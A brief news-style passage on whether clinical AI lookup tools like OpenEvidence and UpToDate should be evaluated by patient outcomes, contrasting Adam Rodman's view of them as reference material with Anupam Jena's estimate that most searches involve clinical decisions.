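Adam Rodman, a physician and co-author of NOHARM, questions whether these tools should be judged by their effect on patient outcomes. He regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference material, which he thinks nobody necessarily expects to affect outcomes. He uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. But Anupam Jena, the corresponding author of the *JAMA* study, estimates that in about 60% of searches a physician is making a clinical decision, typically by describing a patient and asking what to do, as Boing Boing reports.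 A tool that answers such questions can affect patients directly, so trials could measure its effect on prescribing errors or missed follow-up.
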